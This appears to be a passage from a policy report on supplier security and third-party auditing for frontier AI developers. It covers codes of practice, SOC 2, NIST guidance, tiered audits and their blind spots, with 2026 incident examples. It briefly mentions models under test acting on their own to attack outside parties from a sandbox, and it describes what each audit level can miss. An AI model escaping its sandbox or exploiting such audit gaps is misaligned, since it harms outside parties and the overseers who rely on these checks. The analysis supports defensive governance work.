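The UK Government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* has the plainest rule about suppliers. A developer that works with an external provider "shall undertake a due diligence assessment" and should ensure that the provider follows the same code. This would cover data contractors, testers and cloud hosts, whether or not they hold model weights. But the code is voluntary and sets baseline requirements for AI systems of all kinds. According to Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, it is also meant to be the basis for a global standard.

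| Rules | Legal force | A host with unreleased weights | An outsider with API access only |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Detailed security measures | Evaluators need "appropriate" security; other users barely covered |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Developer must publish and follow its own measures | No security requirement |
| UK code | Voluntary | Due diligence on the host | Due diligence on the outsider's organisation |

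Companies in other industries have done this kind of due diligence for decades. The customer usually starts by sending the supplier a questionnaire on topics such as passwords, backups and staff vetting, and may then ask for an independent certificate or report. A SOC 2 report, for example, gives an accountant's opinion on a supplier's security controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report tests whether they worked over a period of months. Important contracts often add a right to audit, which lets the customer inspect the supplier.

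NIST's guidance on supply-chain risk recommends that an organisation rank suppliers by the damage each could do, write security requirements into contracts, have suppliers pass those requirements on to their own suppliers, and keep checking suppliers afterwards.

Much of this would have helped in 2026. A good questionnaire would have covered whether Mercor installed new software releases automatically. Requirements that vendors pass on to their own suppliers could have reached the cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. Ranking outside parties by possible damage would have put Anthropic's feedback vendors near the top, because their workers used powerful models without biological filters.

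These checks also have limits. Suppliers fill in questionnaires themselves, and a SOC 2 report covers only the systems within its agreed scope. A right to audit is of little use with a host like Amazon, which normally offers its standard reports instead of letting each customer inspect its data centres.

Supplier checks are mainly designed to stop intruders and protect customers' data, so they can miss the harm that a model acting on its own does to outside parties. Irregular reports no breach of its customers' data, so it might have passed such a check while its tests were attacking outside parties. To find the problem, an assessor would have had to examine what could leave the sandbox and whom it could hurt.

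A certificate can also become misleading without any change by the supplier. For example, AISI's open internet connection became more dangerous as the models AISI tested improved. An annual review might miss this, because developers release new models every few months. A tester's approval should therefore name the model it covers and expire when a more capable one arrives.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes something similar for developers. Under its "live certification", an audit's conclusion would depend on stated conditions, such as the model version and safety settings, and an important change to them would suspend or downgrade it. Applying this to outside testers would add some work to each new evaluation, but it would have made somebody reconsider AISI's connection before the July runs.

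### What an auditor would inspect

Somebody independent has to verify that the developer carries out its checks on suppliers. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage, proposes four levels of audit. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

| Level | Duration | What auditors inspect | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | One system through an API, plus selected documents | Practices that differ from the documents | $300,000–600,000 |
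| 2 | Several months or more | Important systems in grey-box depth, records of incidents, staff in several departments | Problems in systems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Any system, decision or relevant employee, with continuous monitoring | Collusion between several parties; hardware tampered with before delivery | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Everything, including data centres at short notice and samples of the chips | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

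The paper recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. Level 3 might be feasible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but only if heavy investment had begun in early 2026. Level 4 is designed for cases where nobody trusts the developer, such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

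Suppliers are only partly in scope, because the paper proposes audits of developers and not a separate audit of each contractor or host. But it warns against "portfolio blindness", the mistake of examining a company's best-known product and missing a riskier version elsewhere, such as a preview version for partners or weights sent to a customer's data centre. Auditors may also contact outside parties to establish what work they do for the developer.

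A level 1 auditor would probably have missed the unfiltered feedback platforms. The audit would have covered one system and relied heavily on Anthropic's own account, and Anthropic did not know that the filters were off. A level 2 auditor would have found the platforms only if the sample included them. A level 3 auditor should have found them, because that audit covers everything the company does. It would be cheaper than a level 3 audit to keep the level 2 audit and require it to cover every route by which outsiders reach an unreleased model.

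*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more modest check, in which an outsider reviews whether a developer follows its own framework, without judging whether the framework is good enough. In the simplest version, a large accounting firm reads organisation charts and public documents, and only the fact that a review took place is published. The most thorough version adds domain experts, interviews and technical evidence. Reviewers turn each promise into specific controls to test, and some releases are delayed until the company complies in the most important areas.

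A reviewer could, for instance, test a promise to protect weights from outsiders by asking for a list of every host and then trying a login that should have expired. Such a review might have resolved at least the factual part of the 2025 dispute over Anthropic's ASL-3 commitments. But if the developer's framework excluded a cloud host's staff, the reviewer would have to exclude them too. Homewood and colleagues' method is therefore best for checking promises a developer has already made about its suppliers.

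The Frontier Model Forum has also published best practices for third-party assessment, which *Frontier AI Auditing* lists as an encouraging but early step. The practices are guidance from an industry group, so a developer that ignores them faces no legal penalty.

### Auditors as another way in

The main objection to audits is that they give another outsider privileged access. An auditor may learn how a company's security works, which suppliers it uses and where its weaknesses are. Anyone who breaks into the auditor's files learns the same things.

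Homewood and colleagues take the objection seriously, citing a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, or about 12 a year. That figure covers third parties of every kind and doesn't show how many companies used outside reviewers without an incident.

Their other example is the theft of customer data from the bank Capital One, which they attribute to an Amazon insider who found a weakness during a compliance review. US prosecutors instead described a former Amazon employee who used a home-made tool to scan for badly configured accounts. The case shows the danger of people who know a host's systems well, but it is poor evidence of the risk from reviewers.

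They reply that other industries already manage this risk. A developer can vet reviewers as it vets new staff, record every file they open, divide sensitive material among them and make them read it in a supervised room. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds monitored company devices and professional penalties for leaks, much like the arrangements for embedded assessors. It also expresses hope that cryptography will one day let a company prove a claim without showing the data behind it. Anthropic and AISI have tried private testing on protected hardware, but only with small models not in production. Attacks like TEE.fail are a reason not to rely on such hardware alone.

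These precautions should make a small audit acceptably safe. They become harder to maintain at the higher levels, where several teams would have access to everything. At level 3, an oversight body would also receive the unredacted reports. That body would be as attractive to a spy as a government tester that works with every laboratory.

An auditor needs far less access to check a developer's suppliers. Without seeing the weights or details of how the model was trained, the auditor can verify who holds it, which permissions each outsider has and whether a sandbox is closed. The list of suppliers and permissions is also sensitive, because it would show an attacker where to start, but the auditor can read it at the developer's office without taking a copy.
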